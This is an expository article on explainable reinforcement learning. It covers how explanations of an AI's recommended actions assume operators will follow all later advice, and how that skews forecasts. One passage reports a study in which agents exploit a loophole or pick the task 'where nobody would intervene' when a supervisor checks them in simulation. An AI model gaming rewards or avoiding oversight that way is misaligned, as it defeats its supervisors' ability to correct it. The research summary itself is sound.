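# Explanations that assume AI recommendations will be followed, and how to correct them

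## What an explanation of a recommended action predicts

Some artificial intelligence systems recommend actions to people who make the final decision. For example, they advise a grid controller on which switches to throw or a student on which courses to take. A recommendation alone is hard to judge, so designers often attach an explanation. One common kind, the expected-outcome explanation, justifies the action by describing what will probably happen after it, and when. This prediction requires an assumption about what people will do next, because most outcomes worth caring about depend on several decisions in a row. The usual assumption is that every later decision will be the one the AI would make. That is true when a machine acts alone, but it may be false when a person follows only some of the advice, and the explanation may then describe outcomes that never happen.

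Most of the methods come from explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make the choices of systems that learn by trial and error understandable. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcomes. One of the oldest, from 2011, is a course adviser that tells students which later courses a recommended course would let them take.

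A more pressing case is the power grid, where control room operators must keep every high-voltage line below its thermal limit. When a line is about to exceed its limit, the operator can order generators to change their output, which is expensive, or reroute the current by switching connections inside a substation. Switching is cheap, but there are far too many possible configurations to search by hand. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak et al., 2023) describes a prototype assistant for this job, built on a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. When the software detects an approaching overload, it gives the operator a ranked list of remedies within three seconds, each a single switching action or a sequence of them. The operator can test each remedy's projected effect in a load-flow simulation before confirming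 one for execution. The team had originally trained the assistant's underlying agent to run the grid without a human.

Some control rooms already use similar tools. The grid company TenneT uses GridOptions, which the research review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes as the first decision-support tool for switching remedies to be used in a real control room. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues studied all eight of its users, who were senior operators. An operator checks the next 24 hours' forecast under the default plan for congested hours, compares how heavily each strategy proposed by GridOptions would load the lines, and then opens a substation drawing to see the exact switches. The operators make every decision and carry it out themselves. TenneT and its French counterpart RTE also contribute to LF Energy's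 *AINETUS*, an open-source project for grid assistants in which explanation is a core component.

A forecast that runs over several hours usually covers more than one decision. Fuxjäger and colleagues give the example of a simulated summer day on which a power line will pass its limit at 8:00. Their agent relieves the line with a switching move. By about 9:30, pressure on the grid has grown and the move is no longer enough, so the agent also adjusts some generators. A forecast made at 8:00 for the whole morning therefore has to account for the later decision too.

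### States, actions and what follows them

Reinforcement learning treats problems like this one as Markov decision processes. At each time step the world is in some *state* s, which for a grid includes the line loads, switch positions, generator output and demand. Somebody takes an *action* a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each step also yields a *reward* r, a number measuring how well the step went. In the grid assistant's training, the reward was lower the more the lines overflowed.

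A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The recommended policy, π, is the one the AI would carry out if the operator accepted every recommendation. An operator who accepts some recommendations and overrides others also follows a policy, μ, which may differ from π.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value, so with γ = 0.95 a reward four steps ahead keeps about 81% of its worth. Adding up all the discounted rewards gives the *return*. The value of an action is then an expected return:

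Q^π(s,a) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

Here E is the average over all possible random outcomes. Saulières states the definition in words as the return from taking a in s "and subsequently following π".

Replacing the reward in this formula with any measurable outcome o, such as fuel burned or the number of switches thrown, gives a *generalized value function*, Q_o^π(s,a). This is the expected discounted total of o from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

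A total like this explains little. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up or down. Up leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, four steps away. Down leads past four coins worth 1 point each, one per step. With γ = 0.95, the value of going up is 3.26 and the value of going down is 3.52. These numbers are nearly the same, and nobody could tell from them that one path has a single late prize and the other a series of small early ones. Towers and colleagues therefore trained agents to output the next several expected rewards separately.

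### Temporal Policy Decomposition

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, restore the timing for any outcome, and for a policy that somebody else has already trained. Their basic quantity is the expected future outcome after h steps:

O_h^π(s,a) = E[ outcome at step h | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

An explanation is the series of these numbers for h = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Discount each one, add them up, and the generalized value comes back:

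Q_o^π(s,a) = O_0^π(s,a) + γ O_1^π(s,a) + γ² O_2^π(s,a) + …

The series has to stop at some horizon H. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the omitted terms add up to at most γ^H/(1−γ), but this bound can be weak. With γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 30 steps, the omitted terms could add up to 74, while the whole series cannot exceed 100. In practice, the horizon has to be long enough for the task to be mostly over.

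Outcomes are easiest to understand when they are events. If o equals 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, then O_h^π is the probability that the event happens at step h. If exactly one event in a set happens at each step, and each event has a fixed reward, then the event probabilities also determine the expected reward at every step.

To learn these numbers, Ruggeri and colleagues go through an intermediate quantity, the *fixed-horizon value* Q_h, which is the expected discounted total of the outcome over the first h steps only. Q_0 is zero. Suppose the system takes action a_t in state s_t, observes outcome o_t and lands in state s_{t+1}. The algorithm computes a target

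G_h = o_t + γ Q_{h−1}(s_{t+1}, a′), where a′ is a fresh draw from π in state s_{t+1}

and moves its old estimate part of the way towards it:

Q_h(s_t,a_t) ← Q_h(s_t,a_t) + α [ G_h − Q_h(s_t,a_t) ]

where α is the learning rate. Five steps' worth of outcome, in other words, is one step's worth just observed plus four steps' worth from wherever the world has landed. Since each horizon depends only on the next shorter one, convergence can spread upwards from the shortest, and this is how Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates reach the true values. Their proof covers the version that stores one number per state and action, and it requires data that keep revisiting every such pair and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace.

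Subtracting the values for neighbouring horizons then isolates a single step: O_h = (Q_{h+1} − Q_h)/γ^h. With no discounting, if the expected number of pickups is 0.1 in the first four steps and 0.7 in the first five, the chance of a pickup in the fifth step is 0.6.

The update above can learn from actions a_t chosen by any exploratory behaviour, because the algorithm draws a′ from π regardless of what the explorer did next. Learning about one policy from data that another policy generated is called *off-policy* learning. Averaging what happened h steps after each action would be simpler, but it works only on data in which π chose all the actions in between, and a policy that always picks its highest-ranked action provides little data on the alternatives. Off-policy learning lets the method explain actions the AI would not choose, so a user can ask why the AI prefers one action to another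 and get the two series side by side.

"Off-policy" describes where the data come from, though. The forecast is still about π, because it assumes that the rejected action is taken for one step and π is followed from the second step on.

### The taxi with ten units of fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method in a small simulation where a taxi must pick up a passenger and drop them off. Each move uses one unit of fuel, even when traffic makes the move fail, which happens one time in ten. The taxi gains 10 points for a pickup and 20 for a drop-off, and loses 1 point per move and 100 if it runs out of fuel. The researchers trained a near-optimal policy over 500,000 steps, then trained explainers over 5 million steps for six events: drop-off, pickup, refuelling, failure, traffic and an ordinary move.

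Two states that differ only in fuel level have very different explanations. With 10 units, the pickup probability peaks at steps 4–5 and the drop-off probability at steps 9–10, so the taxi is heading straight for the passenger. With 9 units, refuelling is likely somewhere in steps 4–12, and pickup and drop-off are predicted only from step 18 onwards. An observer can infer from this difference the fuel threshold that the policy has learned. The 10-unit forecast still gives refuelling some probability because the policy sends the taxi to the petrol station if it gets stuck in traffic early on.

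A second example compares two first moves from the same state. The policy chooses south, which leads to a pickup most likely at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, with a probability of about one half of running out of fuel at step 6. If it moves east instead, it refuels before doing anything else. The reward forecasts show why south is better despite its fuel risk. The eastward route eventually carries a similar risk of running out of fuel, is longer, and loses reward for refuelling. By step 29, the expected return is clearly higher for south.

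To check the forecasts, the researchers computed the exact answers by dynamic programming, which is possible only because the taxi world is small and its rules are known. They compared the forecasts with the exact answers over the states that the policy reached in 10,000 episodes, and repeated this in ten independent runs. The table gives averages over those runs, with squared errors in units of 0.0001.

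| Event | Mean squared error, chosen actions | Mean squared error, other actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Failure | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Move | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The estimates are very good on average, and even the worst mean squared error corresponds to a typical miss of about two and a half percentage points. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable and trustworthy, which seems too generous given the last column. For actions the policy would not take, a probability can be off by 0.34 for failure and 0.78 for an ordinary move, and those are the actions a sceptical user would ask about. The estimates also start at zero and mostly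 stay too low, so some of the missing probability ends up in a leftover category that the charts label "terminated/unknown".

All of these evaluations measure how closely the forecasts match what happens under π. Ruggeri and colleagues ran no study with people, so they didn't test whether the forecasts help anyone. This is common in the field, where Saulières found user studies in only 55 of 238 works.

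### Splitting by type of reward, and by source of influence

Other methods cut up the same future differently. *Reward decomposition* sorts it by kind. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful types before training begins, so that the agent learns a separate value for each. An earlier survey that shares its title with Saulières's, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the formula as a plain sum over the types c:

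Q^π(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c^π(s,a)

For the drone, one component would hold the coins and another the treasure, and a bar chart of the differences would show the gains and losses from choosing one route over another. When there are many reward types, Juozapaitis and colleagues reduce the chart to a minimum sufficient explanation, a small set of types that is enough to account for the preference. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, tried such bars on non-experts and described them as "predictions of future types of rewards". The bars don't show when the rewards are expected. Temporal Policy Decomposition can add this, since its outcomes can be the reward components, with one series for each.

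In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) consider a robot that goes down and around a wall when the way up looks shorter. The user asks why it did not go up. Answering that up has the lower expected value would be truthful but useless. So alongside the agent they train an *influence predictor* for each source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous staircase. Each predictor learns from the agent's own experience but uses only the absolute value of the reward from its own source, so its output measures how strongly that source bears on a given state and action.

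When the user asks about an alternative action, the system generates two trajectories. One follows the agent's own plan, and the other forces the user's proposed action and lets the agent complete the rest. The system compares the average influences along the two and describes the largest differences in a sentence, in this case that going up would pass close to the stairs. The user can act on this, for example by blocking off the stairs. In the human evaluation, people who received these explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better than people who received other standard types. The explanations are less precise about outcomes, because the strength of the stairs' influence does not give the probability of falling down them. Other methods map the states an agent intends to reach, or compare its policy with one that the user proposes.

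These explanations all assume that the agent's policy, π, will choose the later actions. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the return from taking a and following π afterwards, and generalized values and reward components make the same assumption. The learning rule in Temporal Policy Decomposition draws the next action, a′, from π, while Towers and colleagues' version uses the agent's best next action. What an explanation assumes about the actions after the one it explains could be called its *continuation assumption*, though this is not an established term. Experiential Explanations give the user the most control, since a user may specify a whole sequence of actions instead of one, but the agent's own planning still determines every action after that sequence ends.

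## How an operator's deviation makes the prediction wrong

A two-step decision problem can show the effect of the continuation assumption. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025) use this problem in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* to study plans whose parts depend on each other. The operator starts in state S1 and chooses between two actions. The usual action, A1, earns 1 point and leaves the operator in S1. The other, A2, earns 0.5 points and leads to state S2, where choosing A2 again earns 2.5 points and choosing A1 earns 1. There is no discounting.

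Without advice, the operator takes A1 twice and earns 2 points. The AI recommends A2 both times, which earns 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. But an operator who follows the first recommendation and then returns to A1 earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, less than without advice. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez compare plans like this to fetching a key that opens a shortcut. The detour wastes time unless the walker then takes the shortcut.

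Let p be the probability that an operator who has accepted the first recommendation also follows the second. The first step is then worth

0.5 + 2.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1.5 + 1.5p

which is more than the usual 2 points only if p is greater than 1/3. An expected-outcome explanation that continues with the AI's own policy gives every operator the same figure, 3.

| Follow-through probability p | Forecast for the first step | What the operator can really expect | Usual course |
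|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

When p is 0.5 or 0.8, the forecast is too high but the advice is still good. In the top two rows, the explanation supports a step that leaves the operator worse off.

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez also give the problem a second set of rewards, in which A2 always earns 1.5 and A1 always earns 1. The recommendations are the same as before and so is the forecast of 3. This time, though, accepting only the first one earns 2.5, so it beats the usual course whatever the operator does next. Someone who saw only the recommendation and its forecast could not tell which of these two problems they were in. (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez say that the two decisions are strategically linked under the first set of rewards and not under the second, and they propose a score for the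 strength of the link.)

### Rejecting, deviating later, and asking about an alternative

Operators can depart from the advice in three ways, and each does something different to the forecast.

An operator may reject the recommended action, A2, and take A1 instead, so nobody sees what would have followed A2. Whether this makes the forecast wrong depends on its wording. A rejection doesn't falsify "If you accept, the line will stay below its limit all morning", but it may falsify "The line will stay below its limit all morning". At least everyone knows that the operator isn't following the plan, and the assistant can compute new advice from the new state.

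A more awkward case is an operator who accepts the recommended action but deviates later. On the simulated grid's summer morning, an operator might accept the cheap switching move at 8:00, then reject the expensive generator changes at 9:30. By then the forecast that justified the switching move is an hour and a half old, and nobody has a particular reason to go back and notice that it depended on both decisions.

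The last case is an operator who wants to compare the recommendation with an action of their own. The prediction follows the operator's action for one step, then assumes the AI takes over. A clear example is COViz, a system for a simulated motorway described in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023). COViz saves the traffic situation, forces the driving agent to take an alternative action, and then lets the agent drive under its own policy for a few more steps (the trajectory length in their studies was seven). It shows the outcomes of the agent's own choice and the alternative together, as two cars that start from the same spot and move apart.

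By default, the alternative in COViz is the agent's second-best action, and Amitai and colleagues leave user-chosen alternatives to future work. If a human driver could ask about a risky lane change, the display would show the lane change followed by several steps of the agent's driving. If the agent is better than the driver at getting out of trouble, the lane change will look safer than it would be with the driver in control. A shorter trajectory would reduce the problem but, as Amitai and colleagues note, too short a trajectory ends before the difference between the actions shows. COViz had another purpose, however. Participants in the studies had to work out what the agent preferred, and the agent's own driving is the right continuation for that.

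van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, give the user's idea more room. A user can ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The system turns the second half of the question into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's action values wherever the user's route calls for a different action. It then simulates both policies and reports how their consequences differ. However, the bonus shrinks with distance from the present state. Its weight is exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance and σ is a setting, so it falls to 37% at distance σ, to 2% at 2σ, and to almost nothing at 3σ. Past that point the simulated user is the agent again. Even nearby, depending on the settings, the simulation may depart from the user's route if that pays better in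 the long run.

An operator's deviation may matter more because people seem to like long forecasts. In a pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues, the 82 participants tended to prefer explanations about a whole policy to explanations about a single action. A whole-policy explanation includes many more later decisions that an operator could change.

### How large the error in the return can be

Listing every path was an easy way to find the error in the two-step example, but the general case requires the *performance difference lemma*. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits one of the lemma's first statements to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*.

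The lemma needs two more definitions. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when π makes every decision, including the first. The *advantage* of an action,

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

is what the operator gains or loses by taking a once and obeying from then on. If the AI has exactly one recommendation for each state, accepting it has an advantage of zero. Rejecting a good recommendation has a negative advantage.

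For any two policies, the lemma gives

V^μ(s) − V^π(s) = E[ A^π(s_0,a_0) + γ A^π(s_1,a_1) + γ² A^π(s_2,a_2) + … | start in s, follow μ ]

Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, and the version here drops that scaling. The proof considers an operator who follows μ and gets a new forecast after every action, each assuming that the operator will follow every recommendation from then on. In state s_t the forecast is V^π(s_t). After the operator takes a_t, collects the reward and reaches the next state, the forecast becomes r_t + γ V^π(s_{t+1}), which on average equals Q^π(s_t,a_t). So each action changes the forecast, on average, by its advantage. Adding up these changes with the right discounts cancels all the intermediate forecasts and leaves the return the operator actually collected minus the original forecast.

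An explanation takes the first action as given. Q^π(s,a) and Q^μ(s,a) therefore agree about the first reward and about where the world goes next, and the advantage at step zero drops out:

Q^π(s,a) − Q^μ(s,a) = −E[ γ A^π(s_1,a_1) + γ² A^π(s_2,a_2) + … | start in s, take a, then follow μ ]

The left side is the forecast minus the truth. In the two-step example only one later decision matters. In S2 the recommended action is worth 2.5 and the usual one 1, so deviating has an advantage of −1.5, and it happens with probability 1 − p. The error is 1.5(1 − p), which agrees with the table. (*Policy Optimization via Adv2* states the lemma for problems with a fixed number of steps, as this one needs.)

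If π is optimal, no action has a positive advantage in any state. Every term in the sum is then zero or negative, so the explanation's forecast of the return is either exact or too high on average. Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019) derive the same inequality for action values in *Reinforcement Learning*, as a step in proving a standard theorem about optimal policies.

That result depends on the AI's policy being optimal in every state the operator might reach, including states the AI's plan would avoid. Suppose the AI in the two-step example used one fixed rule per state, such as "in S1, take A2", regardless of how many steps remain. If the operator asks about their own action, A1, the forecast returns them to S1 with one step left. Under the fixed rule, the AI then takes A2 for 0.5 points, with no time left to collect the reward in S2. The forecast for the operator's action would be 1 + 0.5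 = 1.5, although the operator would earn 2 if left alone. For an operator who never follows the AI's later recommendations, the explanation would show 3 points for the AI's action and 1.5 for the operator's, when the true values are 1.5 and 2. A policy that accounts for the remaining steps would take A1 at the end, making the forecast for the operator's own action correct.

Optimal here also means optimal in the real world, not just in the AI's model of it. An operator who knows about a maintenance crew that the software has no record of may well do better by deviating. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give an artificial example in which the AI and the human both have something to contribute. With a discount factor of 0.5, following only the human's habits yields 0.5 and following only the AI's policy yields 0.55. A human who follows each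 recommendation half the time gets 0.775, so a forecast that assumes full obedience would be too low. They point out that a mix can't outperform both policies if either is already optimal.

Changing one reward in the same example shows the opposite. The decision maker has two routes to a state that gives 1 point at every step forever, and habitually takes the familiar one. The AI recommends the unfamiliar route because it gives a one-off bonus of 0.1. But that route includes a second choice, where the decision maker's habits lead to a state that gives −1 at every step forever. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compare this to a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the old habits have an expected return of 98.0, and the forecast for accepting the AI's first recommendation is 98.1. Somebody who accepts it and then follows the next one nine times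 out of ten can expect only about 78.5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level short of perfect, there are problems in which the loss compared with ignoring the AI is arbitrarily large.

### A bound, and how to read it

The formula also gives a limit on the error. Suppose that in any state the operator deviates with probability at most ε, and that the costliest single deviation, followed by perfect obedience, loses Δ. Each later step then adds at most εΔ to the error before discounting. The sum of γ, γ², γ³ and so on is γ/(1 − γ), so

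Q^π(s,a) − Q^μ(s,a) ≤ γεΔ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 1, this comes to 1.9. An operator who follows nine recommendations out of ten could fall short of the forecast by almost twice the loss from the worst single deviation.

A deviation rate of 10% may be optimistic. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time. At that rate the bound rises to about 13.5.

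The bound assumes the operator could make the worst possible mistake at every step, which is rarely realistic. In the example with the unfamiliar route, Δ is 198, because one wrong turn changes the reward from +1 to −1 at every later step. With ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,960, a hundred times the true error of 19.6, because a mistake of that size is possible at only one step. Designers who want a usable number have to estimate the formula itself, which requires knowing where operators deviate and how much reward each deviation loses.

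They also have to look at the states that the operator reaches, because the formula averages over those and not the states that the AI would reach. Kakade and Langford analysed a policy that follows π most of the time but, with a small probability α at each step, picks an action from another policy. To a first approximation, its performance changes in proportion to α, and the size of the change depends only on advantages in states that π visits. The correction for visiting different states is of order α². So a designer could estimate the error from the AI's own trajectories if the operator deviates rarely, but if the operator deviates often, those trajectories may never pass through the states that matter. This also limits how reassuring the accuracy figures for the taxi explainer are, since they come from states that the taxi's own policy reached.

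When an explanation compares two actions, the error in the predicted gap between them is the difference between the errors in the two forecasts. Even if π is optimal and both forecasts are too high, the predicted gap may be too wide or too narrow, depending on which action needs more skilled follow-up. The recommended action is still better as long as its forecast is too high by less than its predicted lead plus any overestimate for the alternative. In the two-step example, the predicted lead is 3 − 2 = 1 and the forecast for A1 is exact, so A2 is better as long as its forecast is too high by less than 1, which again gives the threshold p > 1/3.

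### Outcomes other than the return

Many explanations forecast events instead of returns. The error formula still holds if the advantage of the reward is replaced with the advantage of the outcome, Q_o^π(s,a) − V_o^π(s), but the sign of the error is no longer guaranteed. An optimal policy maximises only its reward, so deviating from it can make other outcomes more or less likely. The 8:00 forecast understates the risk of an overload if the operator skips a remedy that the AI would have ordered at 9:30, and overstates it if the operator is more cautious than the AI.

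If exactly one event from a list happens at each step, the forecast probabilities add up to 1 and so do the true ones, so a forecast that is too high for one event must be too low for at least one other. In the two-step example, the forecast puts the chance that the operator collects the 2.5 points at 100% when it is actually p, and the chance that the operator returns to the usual action at 0% when it is actually 1 − p.

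Forecasts that go step by step, like those of Ruggeri and colleagues, have one advantage here over a single total, which is that the reader can see which part of the forecast is in danger. The outcome at step 0 depends only on the action being explained, so later behaviour cannot affect it. After that, the AI's future and the operator's future can stay the same until the operator first deviates. The forecast probability of an event at step h can therefore be wrong by at most the chance that a deviation has happened by then. If the operator deviates with probability ε at each step, that chance is

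1 − (1 − ε)^h

Kakade and Langford use the same expression to track how far a mixed policy has diverged from the original. With ε = 0.1, it is 10% at step 1, 41% at step 5 and 65% at step 10. These are upper limits, because many deviations don't affect the predicted event. Still, the later predictions in such a series deserve much less trust than the earlier ones, and the case for a plan whose benefits come late depends entirely on those later predictions.

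### How training builds the assumption in

One term in the learning rule determines whether an explanation module trained on records of real use automatically learns the operators' habits.

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, moves its estimate for the action just taken towards

r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state. The "max" means that the algorithm assumes the best-looking action will come next, regardless of what really came next. Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, say that it approximates the optimal values "independent of the policy being followed". What people do still determines which situations appear in the data, but otherwise it leaves no trace in the final estimates.

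The alternative is an *on-policy* method, which learns about the same behaviour that produced its data. The usual example, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually took next. Sutton and Barto compare the two methods on a grid where the direct route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start, and one choice in ten is random. Q-learning learns values for walking along the edge with no random moves, so it takes that route and sometimes falls when a random move occurs. Sarsa's values account for the random moves, so it learns a longer, safer route and collects more reward during training. An operator who sometimes ignores advice has much the same effect as the random moves.

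In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyze the general case of this problem, in which something, such as a human supervisor, may change an agent's action before it takes effect. They call the agent's intended policy (π here) virtual and the policy actually carried out (μ here) empirical. If learning keeps revisiting every combination of state and action, Q-learning converges to the values that would be optimal if nothing changed the agent's actions. By contrast, for any fixed π, updates that use the executed next action have the true values of the empirical policy as their solution.

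A variant of Sarsa that draws the next action from the agent's intended policy, instead of using the executed action, learns the same values as Q-learning, even though it counts as an on-policy method. The learned values therefore depend on which next action is used in the update, and the on-policy or off-policy label is not enough to determine them.

In one of their experiments, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and in either case can exploit a loophole for one extra point. The real task earns 2 points if the agent does it honestly and 3 if it uses the loophole. But a supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the loophole there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort, which scores −3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning settled on doing the real task with the loophole, and the supervisor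 kept aborting it. An explanation based on the values Q-learning converges to would have predicted +3 for an action that the supervisor turned into −3 every time. The version of Sarsa that learned from executed actions chose the simulation, where nobody would intervene.

The learning rule in Temporal Policy Decomposition draws its next action from the AI's policy, π, as in Q-learning. Even if a designer trained it on ten years of control room logs full of overrides, it would still forecast what happens when operators override nothing. Using the next action in the log instead would make it forecast μ. Ruggeri and colleagues don't do this, and it would defeat their purpose of explaining the AI's policy.

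Learning from logged actions also has problems. In the two-step example, Q-learning values the first step at 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 whatever the log contains, while updates from the logged actions give 1.5 + 1.5p, where p is now the share of past operators who followed through. That share comes only from operators who accepted the first recommendation, and they may be more willing than others to accept the second. The log also contains no evidence about actions that no operator has tried. Finally, the estimate is an average over operators, so it can be wrong for every one of them. If half of the past operators always followed through and half never did, the estimate is 2.25, which is enough to recommend the first step to everyone. But operators in the first group get 3, while those in the second get 1.5 and would have done better with the usual course.

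## The case for describing the AI's own plan

An explanation module that learned from operators' real behaviour would make better predictions, but it might no longer explain the AI's choices. An operator who asks "why did you recommend this?" wants to know what led the AI to its choice, including the later steps of its plan. In the two-step example, the AI recommends A2 because a second A2 earns 2.5 points. Suppose the module has learned that this operator never follows through, and so reports that the first step leads to 1.5 points, against 2 for the usual course. That forecast is correct, but it is an argument against the recommendation, so it doesn't explain why the AI made it. The AI chose A2 by comparing 3 with 2, so a faithful explanation has to give those numbers.

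In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished predictions from expressions of intention. A sentence like "I am going to fail this exam" can be either. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* explains that evidence that something will happen justifies a prediction, while reasons for finding it attractive justify an intention. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Intention*, describes Anscombe's example of a shopper with a shopping list and a detective who follows the shopper and records what goes into the basket. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the shopper changes the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the detective changes the record.

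When an AI carries out its own plan, a single forecast can describe both the plan and what happens. When an AI advises a person, that person may not follow the recommendation. In that case the plan still shows what the AI was aiming for, but it is no longer a good guide to what the person did.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test of intention that works for machines. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good once it was certain to cause the same outcome. A robot that fetches coffee therefore intends to get the beans and run the espresso machine, since it could skip either step if the result were guaranteed anyway. In the two-step example, if A1 also led to S2, taking A1 and then A2 would earn 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 points, and the AI would have no reason to start with A2. Reaching S2 is therefore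 part of its reason for starting with A2. But if the operator always takes A1 at the second step, S2 is worth 1 point, the same as staying in S1, so reaching it is no longer a reason to start with A2.

Intention in this sense depends on the agent's own model of the world, even if the model is wrong. An AI that planned for an obedient operator has reasons that include obedience, whoever is actually in the control room. (An AI that had planned around the operator's real habits could give one answer to both questions.)

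### Belief maps

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) took the same view in their paper on explainable reinforcement learning, *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. They cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. Van der Waa and colleagues had already explained agents by simulating what the agents would do next. Yau and colleagues wanted to show what the agent had expected during learning, which can differ from what a simulation shows.

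Their method trains a *belief map*, H(s,a), alongside the Q-values. The map has one entry for every combination of state and action, and each entry estimates how often the agent will visit that combination after taking a in s, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates a value, the method also updates the map:

H(s_t,a_t) ← H(s_t,a_t) + α [ 1_{s_t,a_t} + γ H(s_{t+1},a*) − H(s_t,a_t) ]

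Here 1_{s_t,a_t} is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule is Q-learning with visits in place of rewards.

Yau and colleagues prove that multiplying each entry of the map by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value. In the two-step example, the finished map for A2 in S1 contains one visit to "A2 in S1", worth 0.5, and one to "A2 in S2", worth 2.5, for a total of 3. The proof is by induction. If the map and the Q-values both start at zero, the sum equals the Q-value before any updates. Each update then mixes old and new in the same proportion for both, with the same assumed next action, so the two stay equal. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action.

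This guarantee ensures that the map matches the agent's Q-values, but not that it matches the world. It holds even halfway through training, when both the map and the Q-values may be badly wrong. It's also weaker than it sounds, because many different maps could add up to the same Q-value. The better reason to trust the map is that the agent learns it from the same experiences as the Q-values, in the same order.

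Yau and colleagues use this ambiguity to argue that nobody can reconstruct an agent's intentions from its values after training. In their example, two routes both end in 2 points. The starting state is worth 2 either way, so its value doesn't show which route the agent expects to take. Temporal Policy Decomposition is still possible because it also learns from the finished policy and new experience. But it estimates what would happen under π, while a belief map records the future that the agent's values were based on. If training went wrong, the two can differ even when the operator follows every recommendation.

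The blackjack example shows such a difference. The agent holds 7 against the dealer's 5 and must decide whether to take another card. Yau and colleagues compare a well-trained agent with one that learned from a small, fixed set of stored experiences. The second agent's belief map gives too much weight to going bust, which explains why it stops too early. No single card can take a hand of 7 past 21, so the busts in its map must come from cards it would take later.

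Somebody deciding whether to take a card needs the true odds, but a developer who wants to know why the agent plays so timidly needs the agent's false ones, because a corrected forecast would hide the fault. An operator might need them too, since an experienced player who saw the map could recognise the exaggerated risk and ignore the advice. Yau and colleagues note that what an agent learned often differs from what later happens when other agents are involved, because those agents can change their behaviour. An operator who stops following the advice would create the same mismatch.

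The guarantee does not cover neural networks, which start from random numbers. The method still produced usable maps for a deep Q-learning agent in a taxi game, though the contrasts between actions were fuzzier. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to try to fix behaviour that was fine, or to hold the wrong party accountable after an accident.

### Prediction estimands in medicine

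The obvious objection is that an operator who must accept or reject a switching move at 8:00 needs to know what will happen to the line, and the AI's reasons matter mostly as evidence about that. A defender of describing the AI's plan can reply that the explanation only has to state its condition, as in "if you also adjust the generators when advised, the line will stay below its limit all morning".

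Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for years, because a patient's risk depends on treatments that nobody has chosen yet. They call the exact quantity a model is meant to estimate its *estimand*. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) argue that every predicted risk should come with a statement of how it handles later treatment. They used data on 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant, to write an imaginary conversation between a doctor and a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis. The doctor gives four figures for the next ten years.

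| Question | What it assumes about transplants | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will I die? | Nobody receives one | 59–62% |
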